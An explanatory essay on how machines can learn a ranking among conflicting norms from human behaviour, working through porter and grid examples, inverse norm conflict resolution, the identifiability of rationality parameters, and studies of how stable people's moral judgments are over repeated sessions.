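# Learning one priority order among norms from people who disagree with each other and with themselves

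## What is a priority order among norms, and how do people depart from one?

A priority order among norms is a ranking that determines which norm to break when it is impossible to keep them all. Engineers need such rankings for machines that work among people. On a highway with a 65 mph limit where most drivers do 80, a self-driving car must either break the limit or drive more slowly than most of the traffic, and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, points out that either choice may raise the risk of an accident. Engineers can write the ranking by hand, or they can learn it from people by recording what they do when norms conflict and working out which norm they put first. Learning it is hard because two people in the same situation may make opposite choices, and so may one person on two different days.

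### Norms and norm conflicts

A norm is a rule about what people should or should not do. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, add that enough members of a community must follow the rule and demand that others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm in this sense, while putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands that others do it. Norms also differ in strength, from what people frown upon to what they forbid, so some violations are more serious than others.

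A norm conflict is a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, gives the case of a shop worker who must answer the phone at once and must also attend to customers at the till. The phone rings while he is serving someone. In the notation of Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, two obligations $\phi$ and $\psi$ conflict when both hold and no one can meet both:

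$$\mathrm{Conflict}(\phi,\psi) \leftrightarrow O\phi \wedge O\psi \wedge \neg\Diamond(\phi\wedge\psi)$$

Standard logics of obligation fail here because one such conflict implies that everything is obligatory. A reasoner therefore also needs a priority structure, the general name for whatever determines which norm gives way. Joyce lists a few maxims from legal tradition: the later norm beats the earlier, the higher authority beats the lower, and the specific rule beats the general one. These maxims help only when someone knows where the norms came from or how their wording compares. Otherwise the evidence has to come from demonstrators, people whose choices or actions serve as data for the learning system. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, for instance, infer the importance of each norm from a demonstrator's behaviour.

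### Three forms of priority structure

Take an invented hospital whose porters have three norms:

- D: deliver urgent supplies on time.
- Y: yield to patients in corridors.
- Q: keep quiet near wards.

A porter is taking blood to an operating theatre, and three patients are walking slowly down the corridor ahead. The porter can wait and deliver the blood one minute late, or push through and deliver it on time, making the patients get out of the way.

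Suppose first that the priority structure consists of numerical weights, say 5 for each minute the blood is late and 2 for each patient the porter fails to yield to. Waiting would make the blood one minute late, for a total of 5, while pushing through would mean failing to yield to three patients, for a total of 6, so the porter should wait. If waiting made the blood two minutes late (10 against 6), or if there were only two patients (5 against 4), the porter should push through.

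A lexicographic order is a strict order in which no amount of violating a lower norm outweighs a violation of a higher one, so it needs no such sums. If D stands above Y, the porter compares the two actions on lateness alone and pushes through, even with thirty patients in the corridor.

A partial order ranks some pairs of norms and leaves others unranked. Waiting is worse on one of the norms D and Y, and pushing through is worse on the other. If the order leaves D and Y unranked, the porter may do either.

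*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) develops the best-known version of this last form for self-driving cars. A rule $r$ assigns every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among some of them. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $y$ violates more than $x$ does.

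In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle and can stay stuck behind it, squeeze past inside the lane, or swing out over the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. Two rules, staying in lane and keeping clear of obstacles, rank between these but are not ranked against each other. Every way past the obstacle beats staying stuck, but squeezing past is neither better nor worse than swinging out. If the designer ranks the lane rule above the clearance rule, squeezing past is best, and if the designer ranks them the other way, the shorter swing is best.

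A designer can always complete a partial order in some such way. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on the result that any rulebook extends to a total order that keeps every preference it already contains, and that whatever is best under the total order is also optimal under the original. But a rulebook can have several completions, and different actions can be best under each.

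Unranked norms are different from equally important ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the usual argument, using Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and to many people it doesn't seem to. Some philosophers answer that one career is better or the two are equal, but that it is vague or unknown which. Shortening the porter's delay by five seconds would break a tie between waiting and pushing through, but it wouldn't decide between them if D and Y are unranked.

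Weights and strict orders are also closer than they look. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses weights that a single parameter spreads further and further apart, until violations of a lower rule can no longer buy anything on a higher one. The simulated cleaning robot of Kasenberg and Scheutz shows how this happens with actual numbers. Its norms carry these weights:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
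| Do not talk to people who are speaking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to itself | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | 40,000 |

Each time step of violation adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight, and each later step counts 1% less than the one before. Leaving a room dirty for ever therefore adds up to a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which is still less than the 200 for a single immediate step of damage, so the weights behave like a strict order between these two norms. They don't between talking and damage, because interrupting people for ever would add up to 500. Penalties are also weighted by their probability. If there is broken glass on the floor and a one-in-eight chance that a person walks in, one step of inaction has an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The damage from vacuuming the glass has a penalty of only 200, so the robot vacuums.

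Wongpiromsarn softens the strict order by giving each rule a threshold and treating everything below it as equally acceptable. If the hospital tolerates a minute's lateness, waiting and pushing through are both acceptable under D, so the choice depends on Y, which favours waiting even though D ranks higher.

All of this assumes that we can tell how far a porter has violated a norm, and for many norms we can't judge that from a single moment. Linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", can express norms about a whole course of behaviour, such as always being quiet near a ward or standing still until the patient has passed. Kasenberg and Scheutz measure a violation by the fewest time steps that must be deleted for the rest of the record to satisfy the norm.

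### A hundred porters

The hospital employs 100 porters, and each of them has a lexicographic order over the three norms.

| Number of porters | Highest norm | Middle norm | Lowest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | D | Y | Q |
| 35 | Y | Q | D |
| 25 | Q | D | Y |

An observer records what the porters do when two of the norms conflict. D conflicts with Y in the blood delivery. Y conflicts with Q when a porter outside a ward can make room for a patient only by reversing a trolley that beeps. Q conflicts with D when the fast route to the theatre runs past the ward doors and the trolley rattles.

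If every porter acts on their own order, 65 put D above Y (the 40 and the 25), 75 put Y above Q (the 40 and the 35), and 60 put Q above D (the 35 and the 25). These three majorities form a Condorcet cycle, even though no porter's own order contains a cycle.

### Four sources of contradiction

Suppose the observer has only the tallies and wants to know why the porters' actions contradict each other. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) names two broad origins of random-looking choice. Different people may choose differently when they face the same problem. The same person may also choose differently when facing it again, by mistake, from a taste for randomizing, or for other reasons.

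A **slip** is an action that goes against the person's own priorities. For example, a porter who puts Y first glances at the clock instead of the corridor and runs into a patient. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) mentions errors in measuring a choice as well as errors in carrying it out. If an observer ticks the wrong box, the data look the same as if the porter had slipped.

**Near-indifference.** Two norms may matter almost equally to a porter, so small things decide which one the porter follows. Unlike after a slip, the porter would stand by either action afterwards. In standard models of choice, randomness is a sign that the options are close in value. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, objects that people also waver when the gap is large but the comparison is hard, as with two job offers that differ in salary, location and work-life balance. A late delivery and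 a startled patient may be hard to compare in the same way.

**Changes of circumstance or mind.** A person who follows one steady policy can look erratic to an observer who ignores the circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, includes the case of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. Circumstances also often decide whether a norm applies. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms held in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms those people named belonged to only one scene. A person who has changed their mind, by contrast, gives a different answer in the same circumstances. Dates reveal such a change, so *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) puts a time stamp on every norm it records.

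**Disagreement between people.** Here nobody is inconsistent. The contradiction only appears when someone puts the records of several people together.

### The same tally from each source

In the conflict between D and Y, 65 of 100 recorded actions favour D. Each of the following hospitals would produce that number.

| Source | What the porters are like | The same porter in the same case again |
|---|---|---|
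| Disagreement | 65 always put D first, 35 always put Y first | Acts the same way |
| Near-indifference | Each of the 100 puts D first with probability 0.65 | May act differently |
| Slips | All 100 put D first but fail to act on it 35% of the time | May act differently, and regret it |
| Circumstances | All 100 put D first unless the patient is on crutches; 35 of the 100 cases involved crutches | Acts the same way, crutches included |
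| Change of mind | All 100 put D first until an accident in the corridor and Y first ever since; 65 records date from before it | Acts differently only if the accident lies in between |

The tally is consistent with a 35% slip rate, though that rate would be alarming in a hospital. Si illustrates the general point with a 60% share for option A over option B. Everyone might pick A six times out of ten, or 60% of people might always pick A while the rest never do.

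Real data have the same ambiguity. In a snack experiment that Si re-examines, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If the data came from one typical eater whose choices depended only on gaps in value, the last figure should be above 84%, because KitKat and fruit snacks are furthest apart in value. The lower figure could mean that those two snacks are hard to compare, or that people rank the snacks differently. The same figures would result if each person always followed one ranking, with 58% ranking KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks, 23% ranking fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's, 16% ranking fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat, and 3% ranking KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's. Si tested both explanations on this experiment and on one about judging how similar images are, and in both, differences between people explained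 the pattern better than hard comparisons did.

Together, the three porter tallies (65, 75 and 60) rule out slips around one shared order, unless porters slip more often than not. If everyone's order were D, Y, Q, 60% of the actions in conflicts between Q and D would have to be slips, and each of the other two orders in the hospital would require an even higher share of slips in one kind of conflict. Near-indifference on one fixed scale of importance fails for a similar reason. But the tallies can't distinguish porters who disagree with each other from porters who each waver between whole orders. If each porter acts on D, Y, Q with probability 0.40 on any given day, on Y, Q, D with probability 0.35 and on Q, D, Y with probability 0.25, the expected tallies exactly match those of the hospital where porters disagree. They also match if all porters switch between the three orders by shift, with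 40, 35 and 25% of each kind of conflict falling in the respective shifts.

The ambiguity also runs in the other direction, because people with no stable ranking can produce totals that look consistent. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, imagine diners of whom half rank chicken, steak, frogs' legs and half rank steak, chicken, frogs' legs. A second group of diners has no stable ranking. Half of them take chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are added, and the other half do the reverse. The restaurant would sell the same dishes in the same proportions to either group, whatever the menu. This match depends on the even split. If the split were 51 to 49 in favor of chicken, at least 2% of the diners would have to hold the chicken-first ranking, though up to 98% could still have no stable ranking.

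To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a record of each person facing the same conflicts many times, with dates and circumstances. Si notes that researchers can rarely collect that many repeated choices from each person, so they usually work with the share of choices pooled across people.

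## What does a method that assumes one consistent person do with contradictory behaviour?

Without repeated records of each person, a learning system has to assume something about where contradictions come from. The simplest assumption, which Kasenberg and Scheutz make in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, is that there is one demonstrator, who always acts on the same priorities. Their method is a useful starting point because a reader can work through a small case by hand and see what happens when the assumption fails.

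### From behaviour to weights

The method takes a list of norms, written in linear temporal logic, and some records of what the demonstrator did. It returns one non-negative weight per norm. The weights must sum to one, since multiplying them all by the same positive number would not change the best action.

The first ingredient is the violation cost, the measure from the previous section that counts deleted time steps. For a course of behaviour $\tau$ and a norm $\phi$, with $J$ as the set of deleted steps and $\gamma$ a little below 1, it is

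$$\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\tau)=\min_{J:\;\tau\setminus J\,\models\,\phi}\;\sum_{t\in J}\gamma^t$$

If a porter's trolley rattles past a ward at steps 3 and 4 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the violation cost of the quiet norm is 0.99³ + 0.99⁴, or about 1.93. Discounting keeps the violation cost finite when someone violates a norm forever, though Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting later violations debatable. Only duration matters, so two steps of rattling have the same violation cost whether they wake one patient or twenty. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this is probably wrong for real moral norms, though they think other measures would fit into the same method.

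The total cost is a weighted sum over the norms:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_w(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Viol}_{\phi_i}(\tau)$$

The method uses this to compute $\mathrm{Viol}_w(s,a)$, the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The state includes any history the norms depend on, such as whether the patient has passed yet.

A perfect norm-follower would always take the cheapest action. The method predicts behaviour with a Boltzmann policy instead, which gives every action some probability and cheaper actions more of it:

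$$\pi_w(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{Viol}_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{Viol}_w(s,a')}}$$

At $\beta=0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the policy gets closer to always taking the lowest-cost one. Kasenberg and Scheutz use this model of random choice, one of several, because they need probabilities that change smoothly with the weights and are never zero, not because they adopt it as a theory of human error. The next step divides by these probabilities.

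That step compares the prediction with an observed policy $\pi^o$, which stands for what the demonstrator did. The measure is relative entropy, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge:

$$C_w(s)=\sum_a \pi^o(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^o(a\mid s)}{\pi_w(a\mid s)}$$

The method sums $C_w(s)$ over the states that someone following $\pi^o$ would pass through, discounting later states. States that never occur in the records contribute nothing.

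Finally, gradient descent searches for the weights that make this sum smallest. A norm's weight goes down if the demonstrator violates the norm more than the current weights predict, and up if the demonstrator violates it less. After each small change, the method moves the weights back to the nearest set that sums to one. The gradient is approximate because it ignores how new weights also change which later actions are best. Kasenberg and Scheutz report that it works well in practice.

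### The grid experiment

The method was tested on a 3-by-3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. One norm requires it to be in the top-left "good" cell at all times, and the other forbids it from ever being in the "bad" cell, which lies directly between the starting cell and the good cell. The agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise.

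The best path depends on how much the bad-cell norm weighs relative to the good-cell norm. Below a ratio of about 1.82, the agent goes straight through the bad cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5, it goes around it through the centre. Between 9.5 and 14, it keeps to the far side of the grid. Above 14, it gives up on the good cell and only avoids the bad one.

Kasenberg and Scheutz chose one pair of weights from each range and had their own planner produce ten episodes of ten steps with each pair. They then ran the method on these episodes with $\beta=150$. They also added two decoy norms that the planner had not used, one for avoiding the good cell and one for staying in the bad cell.

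| Planner's path | True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Recovered weights (good cell, bad cell) | Recovered weights of the decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
| Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| Along the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| Only avoiding the bad cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases the recovered weights lead to exactly the planner's behaviour, even in cells the records never covered. In the fourth the weights fall in the right range, but some of the resulting moves are wrong. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of $\beta$ caused the errors, and say that raising it generally gives better results.

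The recovered weights are less accurate than the behaviour they produce. In the first case the true weights are equal, but the recovered ones differ by a factor of two. No method could do much better from these records, because every ratio below 1.82 produces the same path. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this problem in general in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the rewards someone is pursuing from their behaviour, and usually many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

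A bigger limit for this question is that the demonstrator was a planner. The experiment shows that the method can recover priorities from an agent that acts on them perfectly, but it doesn't test the method on people. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human behaviour visibly differs from data generated under the usual assumptions.

### Nine quiet runs and one loud one

Contradictory behaviour affects the method through the observed policy $\pi^o$. For each state, the method collects every action the demonstrator took there. It treats them all as permissible and gives them equal probability, however often each one occurred.

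This makes sense for the planner, which randomizes only when several actions tie for the lowest cost. Any action it takes even once must be among the best options, and how often it takes that action is due to chance. But with a person, how often they choose each action is most of the evidence about their priorities.

Suppose a porter faces the hospital's conflict between Q and D ten times under identical circumstances, and takes the slow, quiet route nine times and the fast route past the ward once. Let the slow route violate D (deliver on time) by one unit and the fast route violate Q (keep quiet) by one unit. The Boltzmann policy then gives the quiet route the probability

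$$P(\text{quiet})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w_Q-w_D)}}$$

The porter has used both routes, so $\pi^o$ gives each a probability of one half. The relative entropy is zero when $P(\text{quiet})$ is also one half, which requires $w_Q=w_D=0.5$.

A maximum-likelihood fit, which picks the weights that make the actual record most probable, sets $P(\text{quiet})=0.9$ instead. That gives

$$w_Q-w_D=\frac{\ln 9}{\beta}\approx\frac{2.197}{\beta}$$

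At $\beta=5$ the difference is 0.44, so $w_Q=0.72$ and $w_D=0.28$. The two approaches compare as follows for other records:

| Quiet runs out of ten | Equal probability for every observed action ($w_Q$, $w_D$) | Maximum likelihood at $\beta=5$ ($w_Q$, $w_D$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.72, 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.28, 0.72 |

Under the permissible-action rule, a single loud run moves the best-fitting weights from 1 and 0 to a tie, and eight more loud runs don't change them. A robot with tied weights would be indifferent between the two routes. With weights of 0.72 and 0.28, it would keep quiet until the delay exceeded about 2.6 units for each unit of noise.

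More data makes the problem worse, because the method becomes more likely to give the two norms equal weight. If the porter takes the loud route one time in ten on average, the chance of seeing no loud run is 35% in ten runs but only 0.5% in fifty.

Putting the actual shares, 0.9 and 0.1, in $\pi^o$ would fix the problem in this example. Minimizing relative entropy would then give the same answer as maximum likelihood, and the rest of the method could stay as it is. In a longer task, this would also correct the weights of later states. The method weights each later state by how often $\pi^o$ leads there, so it currently counts whatever happens after the porter's one loud turn as if half of all runs had gone that way.

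### Why the ten runs can't determine both β and the weights

The answer of 0.72 and 0.28 depends on having chosen $\beta=5$. The formula for $P(\text{quiet})$ contains only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in weights, so the same ten runs fit all of these equally well:

| $\beta$ | $w_Q$ | $w_D$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
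| 150 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 1.03 |

In the first row, the porter cares far more about quiet than about punctuality but acts on that preference carelessly. This roughly corresponds to the slips in the previous section. In the last row, the porter hardly cares which norm gives way but responds very precisely to a tiny difference, which roughly corresponds to the near-indifference.

Economists face the same problem when they fit models to consumer choices. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show that dividing the random part of a choice by a number has the same effect as multiplying all the preference weights by that number. They add that this number, the scale, may differ between people because factors outside the model sway some people more than others.

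A wrong $\beta$ is often harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in $\beta$, presumably because the inferred rewards can shrink or grow to compensate. But Kasenberg and Scheutz fix the sum of the weights, which prevents this compensation. Fixing the sum doesn't affect which action is best, but it does limit the possible Boltzmann probabilities.

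The high $\beta$ that suited the planner is therefore a bad choice for people. If the true weights were 0.72 and 0.28 and $\beta$ were 150, the one loud run would have a probability of about 2 in $10^{29}$. The fit can only accommodate that run by making the weights almost equal. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports the same asymmetry in simulations, where overestimating $\beta$ hurts the inference more than underestimating it. When the simulated choices were very noisy, estimating $\beta$ from the data worked much better than leaving it at a default of 1, and about as well as knowing the true value.

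Estimating $\beta$ for the porter would require conflicts with different stakes. Suppose the slow route sometimes makes the delivery two units late, and in those cases the porter takes it only half the time. That means two units of lateness weigh as much as one unit of noise, so $w_Q$ is 2/3 and $w_D$ is 1/3. The original nine-to-one split then gives $\beta=3\ln 9$, or about 6.6.

This works only if the Boltzmann formula is right and the same $\beta$ applies to both kinds of delivery. Without assumptions like these, it may be impossible to learn both what people value and how they err. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved several impossibility results for learning the two together from one stream of behaviour. If the learning algorithm is biased towards simple explanations, there are always degenerate solutions that fit the data but get the person's values wrong.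 One such solution might be that the porter wanted every run to go exactly as it did, including the loud one.

### Several people, one set of weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz observe that inverse reinforcement learning deals with conflicting norms by fitting a single reward function, which may be a compromise between conflicting principles. Their own method does something similar if its records come from several people. On the grid, one demonstrator might have a weight ratio of 1 and go through the bad cell, while another has a ratio of 11.5 and keeps to the far side. A compromise ratio of 4 would send the agent through the centre, where neither of them goes.

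The hundred porters are a clearer case. Suppose each of them faces each of the three conflicts once, again with one unit of violation on either side. Both actions occur in every conflict, so the permissible-action rule gives each norm a weight of 1/3. Maximum likelihood at $\beta=5$ gives 0.36 to Y (yield to patients), 0.35 to D and 0.29 to Q. That amounts to the order Y, D, Q, which none of the hundred porters holds. Its predictions are also poor:

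| Conflict | Share among the porters | Share predicted by the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| D put above Y | 65% | 48% |
| Y put above Q | 75% | 58% |
| Q put above D | 60% | 43% |

The fitted weights match the minority's choice in two of the three conflicts. Using frequencies fixes the single-porter case but not this one, because no single set of weights can reproduce three majorities that form a cycle. A method would have to fit several sets of weights, for instance by clustering the demonstrators first.

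### What later methods changed

The running time of the 2018 method grows exponentially with the number of norms. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, call it feasible only in small domains and use no weights in their own method. Their learner watches demonstrators and treats an action as obligatory in a state if it is the only one anyone took there. If demonstrators differ, all the observed actions are permissible and all others are forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, this left the learner with only one allowed action in 278 of the 349 states that mattered for fetching a basket, so it learned the task very quickly.

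The rule assumes that all demonstrators follow the same norms, and it makes a stray action even more damaging than before. After one noisy demonstration past the ward, the rule counts that route as permissible. The learner then looks for the most efficient permissible action, so a robot porter trained this way for speed would go noisily past the ward every time.

Deane and Ray (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat a conflicting demonstration as an exception. Their system learns constraints one at a time and weights them by the order in which it learns them, so later ones can override earlier ones. Their companion paper *Symplex* (2025) also uses norms with exceptions. This approach suits contradictions that come from circumstances, such as an emergency that justifies noise, and perhaps also changes of mind. It looks riskier for slips, because a constraint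 learned late from a mistake could override a sound one.

Other work keeps numerical weights. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) learn weights inside temporal-logic formulas from comparisons, rankings and demonstrations. They turn the search for weights into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, while preserving safety guarantees. They tested the method on robot navigation and real Formula 1 data.

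*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents the method that most directly fixes the nine-to-one problem. The method infers how much weight each agent gives to values such as efficiency and sustainability, rather than to norms. It adjusts the weights until the predicted policy takes each action in each state about as often as the agent did, so nine quiet runs count for more than one loud run. It also fits separate weights to each agent, which avoids a compromise that nobody holds.

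They also use an example to show why such weights need careful reading. A driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A short route through a congested centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, although it is worse on efficiency, the value with the larger weight. With different units for time or fuel, the same weights could favour the other route. Likewise, the porter's weights of 0.72 and 0.28 can be interpreted only once someone has decided how many minutes of delay make one unit.

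Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still assume that each agent chooses rationally according to one fixed set of weights, and they tested the method only on simulated firefighters and drivers. The firefighters varied their actions, but with the same kind of randomness that the learning algorithm assumes. They leave to later work the question of whether the model describes human decisions well enough.

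## How often do people settle the same moral conflict differently?

The porter who took the quiet route nine times out of ten is a made-up example, and there is little evidence on how often real people contradict themselves. Researchers who survey people's moral views to train AI systems almost always question each person only once, as Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Boerstler's team asked the same people about the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

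### The same patients in ten sessions

In each case, participants saw a short list of facts about two patients and chose who should get the one available kidney. In the first study, the facts were the decades of life each patient would gain, the number of dependent children, past drinking and past serious crimes. In the second, they were years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, hours of work after the transplant and obesity. Many of these pairs are norm conflicts. For example, if one patient would gain more years and the other has waited longer, either choice violates a norm that many people hold.

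Each session contained 60 pairs. Most were random, but six appeared in every session. Boerstler and colleagues expected participants to agree almost unanimously on three of these and to disagree on the other three. They swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the facts to make repeats harder to recognise. In the second study, each of the six pairs appeared twice per session, or up to twenty times in all.

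If a participant chose patient A $n_A$ times and patient B $n_B$ times, the stability of the answer is

$$\text{stability}=\frac{\max(n_A,n_B)}{n_A+n_B}$$

Choosing the same patient in eight of ten sessions gives 80%. The minimum is 50%, but even someone who tossed a coin would average about 59% over twenty presentations, because one side usually comes up a little more often. The second study had these results:

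| Pair | Share of the more popular answer | Average stability | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 5 s |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 5 s |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 6 s |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 7 s |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 7 s |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 6 s |

In the first study, only one of the three supposedly controversial pairs divided people (59 to 41%), and its stability was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues report 10 to 18% instability on controversial pairs, but average instability was between 10 and 14% for each of the four pairs that divided people.

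The samples are small. The researchers recruited two samples, of 30 and 82 people, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the answers. People who come back day after day to judge kidney patients may also be more conscientious than those who drop out.

Participants in the second study varied widely in how consistently they answered. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 of the 52 never changed their answer, while three or four were only slightly more consistent than chance. Only five gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. This is a problem for Kasenberg and Scheutz's permissible-action rule, which gives equal probability to every action a demonstrator has ever taken in a state. On each controversial pair, more than half of the participants chose both patients at least once, so the rule would treat all of those participants as undecided.

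Repeated answers also help distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person, which a single tally can't do. In the second controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. The pooled answers split 53 to 47. Average stability was 86%, but it would have been close to the coin-tosser's 59% if everyone had been nearly indifferent. The published average and spread imply that two answers from the same person differed about one time in five, whereas two answers from the whole pool differed about half the time. So most of the split came from disagreement between people, though a fair part came from people changing their own answers.

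### Slips, haste and close calls

Accidental selections explain little of this. In the second study, participants saw a window where they could confirm each choice or go back and change it, and they went back in less than 2% of cases. This check rules out only mistakes that people notice immediately.

Participants took longer when they went against their usual choice on a controversial pair, so they weren't simply rushing. On the second controversial pair, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and usual ones 9.1. The number of facts to compare doesn't explain much of the inconsistency either. Like the patients in the controversial pairs, those in the first uncontroversial pair differed in all five respects, yet people gave the same answer about them 99% of the time.

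How close the two patients were in a participant's own estimation mattered more. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers. With $x_j^A$ as patient A's value on feature $j$ and $w_j$ as the weight the person gives that feature, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\sum_j w_j\,(x_j^A-x_j^B)$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with facts about patients in place of norm violations. Each patient's weighted sum is a priority score. On the controversial pairs, answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores).

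Boerstler and colleagues call these close calls difficult, but they didn't ask anyone how difficult a decision felt. The six repeated pairs also made up a fifth of each session, so they estimated the weights partly from the same answers whose stability the weights are supposed to explain. Given how stable people were on the one-sided pairs, I would expect the link to hold if the weights were estimated from separate answers, but I'm less sure about the size of the correlation.

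The link makes priorities harder to learn. To find out how many years of waiting outweigh ten years of life, a researcher must ask about patients the participant finds hard to choose between. Those answers reveal the most about the participant's trade-off, but they are also the least repeatable. Although the result matters to the patients, some of the instability may not reflect a change in priorities, because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, an indifferent person can choose differently each time while their priorities stay the same.

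### Does the person's whole model change?

Six repeated pairs can't show whether people's priorities shift from day to day or whether people merely waver over particular cases. Boerstler and colleagues therefore trained a separate statistical model on each participant's answers from each session. They used each model to predict the answer for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million in the second study) and counted how often two models agreed.

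| Models compared (second study) | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different participants | 73.4% |
| The same participant in two sessions | 79.6% |
| A perfectly consistent simulated chooser in two sessions | 88.6% |

The simulated chooser follows a lexicographic order. It gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, considers elderly dependents only if waiting times are equal, considers years gained only if those are equal too, and so on. Even for this chooser, models fitted to its answers from different sessions agree only 88.6% of the time, because one session has too few answers to identify the rule. Agreement was nine percentage points lower for real participants, and Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people may change their decision-making model between sessions.

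The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the simulated chooser always chooses consistently. A person with fixed weights who sometimes chose at random when the options were nearly tied would also produce models that agree less often. A fairer benchmark would be a simulated chooser with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise.

People agreed with themselves 79.6% of the time and with strangers 73.4% of the time, but the true gap is probably wider. The models in the top row, which compares different people, used all of each participant's sessions, while those in the middle row, which compares people with themselves, used one session each. Models of single sessions contain more estimation error, which lowers the measured agreement of people with themselves.

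### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Kidney allocation could be an unusual case. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) instead used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. They gave 288 people, mostly British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, and changed the characters' names to make the repetition less obvious. Participants rated whether the character should act on a scale from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not").

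On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or back. The share of reversals ranged from 8% for a dilemma about killing a patient for transplant organs to 20% for one called "Gas". The average reversal covered 3.56 points of a six-point range, so these were not just small shifts around the midpoint. Reversals were also spread across many participants. A third reversed on one dilemma and 16% on two, while 46% never reversed.

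The 14% is close to the figures for kidney patients, though the two measures differ. Someone who chooses the same option with probability 0.86 on every occasion will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time, so the answers to the sacrificial dilemmas were, if anything, more stable than those to the controversial kidney pairs. But most kidney pairs in the surveys are easier than the controversial ones, and the dilemmas include some on which most people agree.

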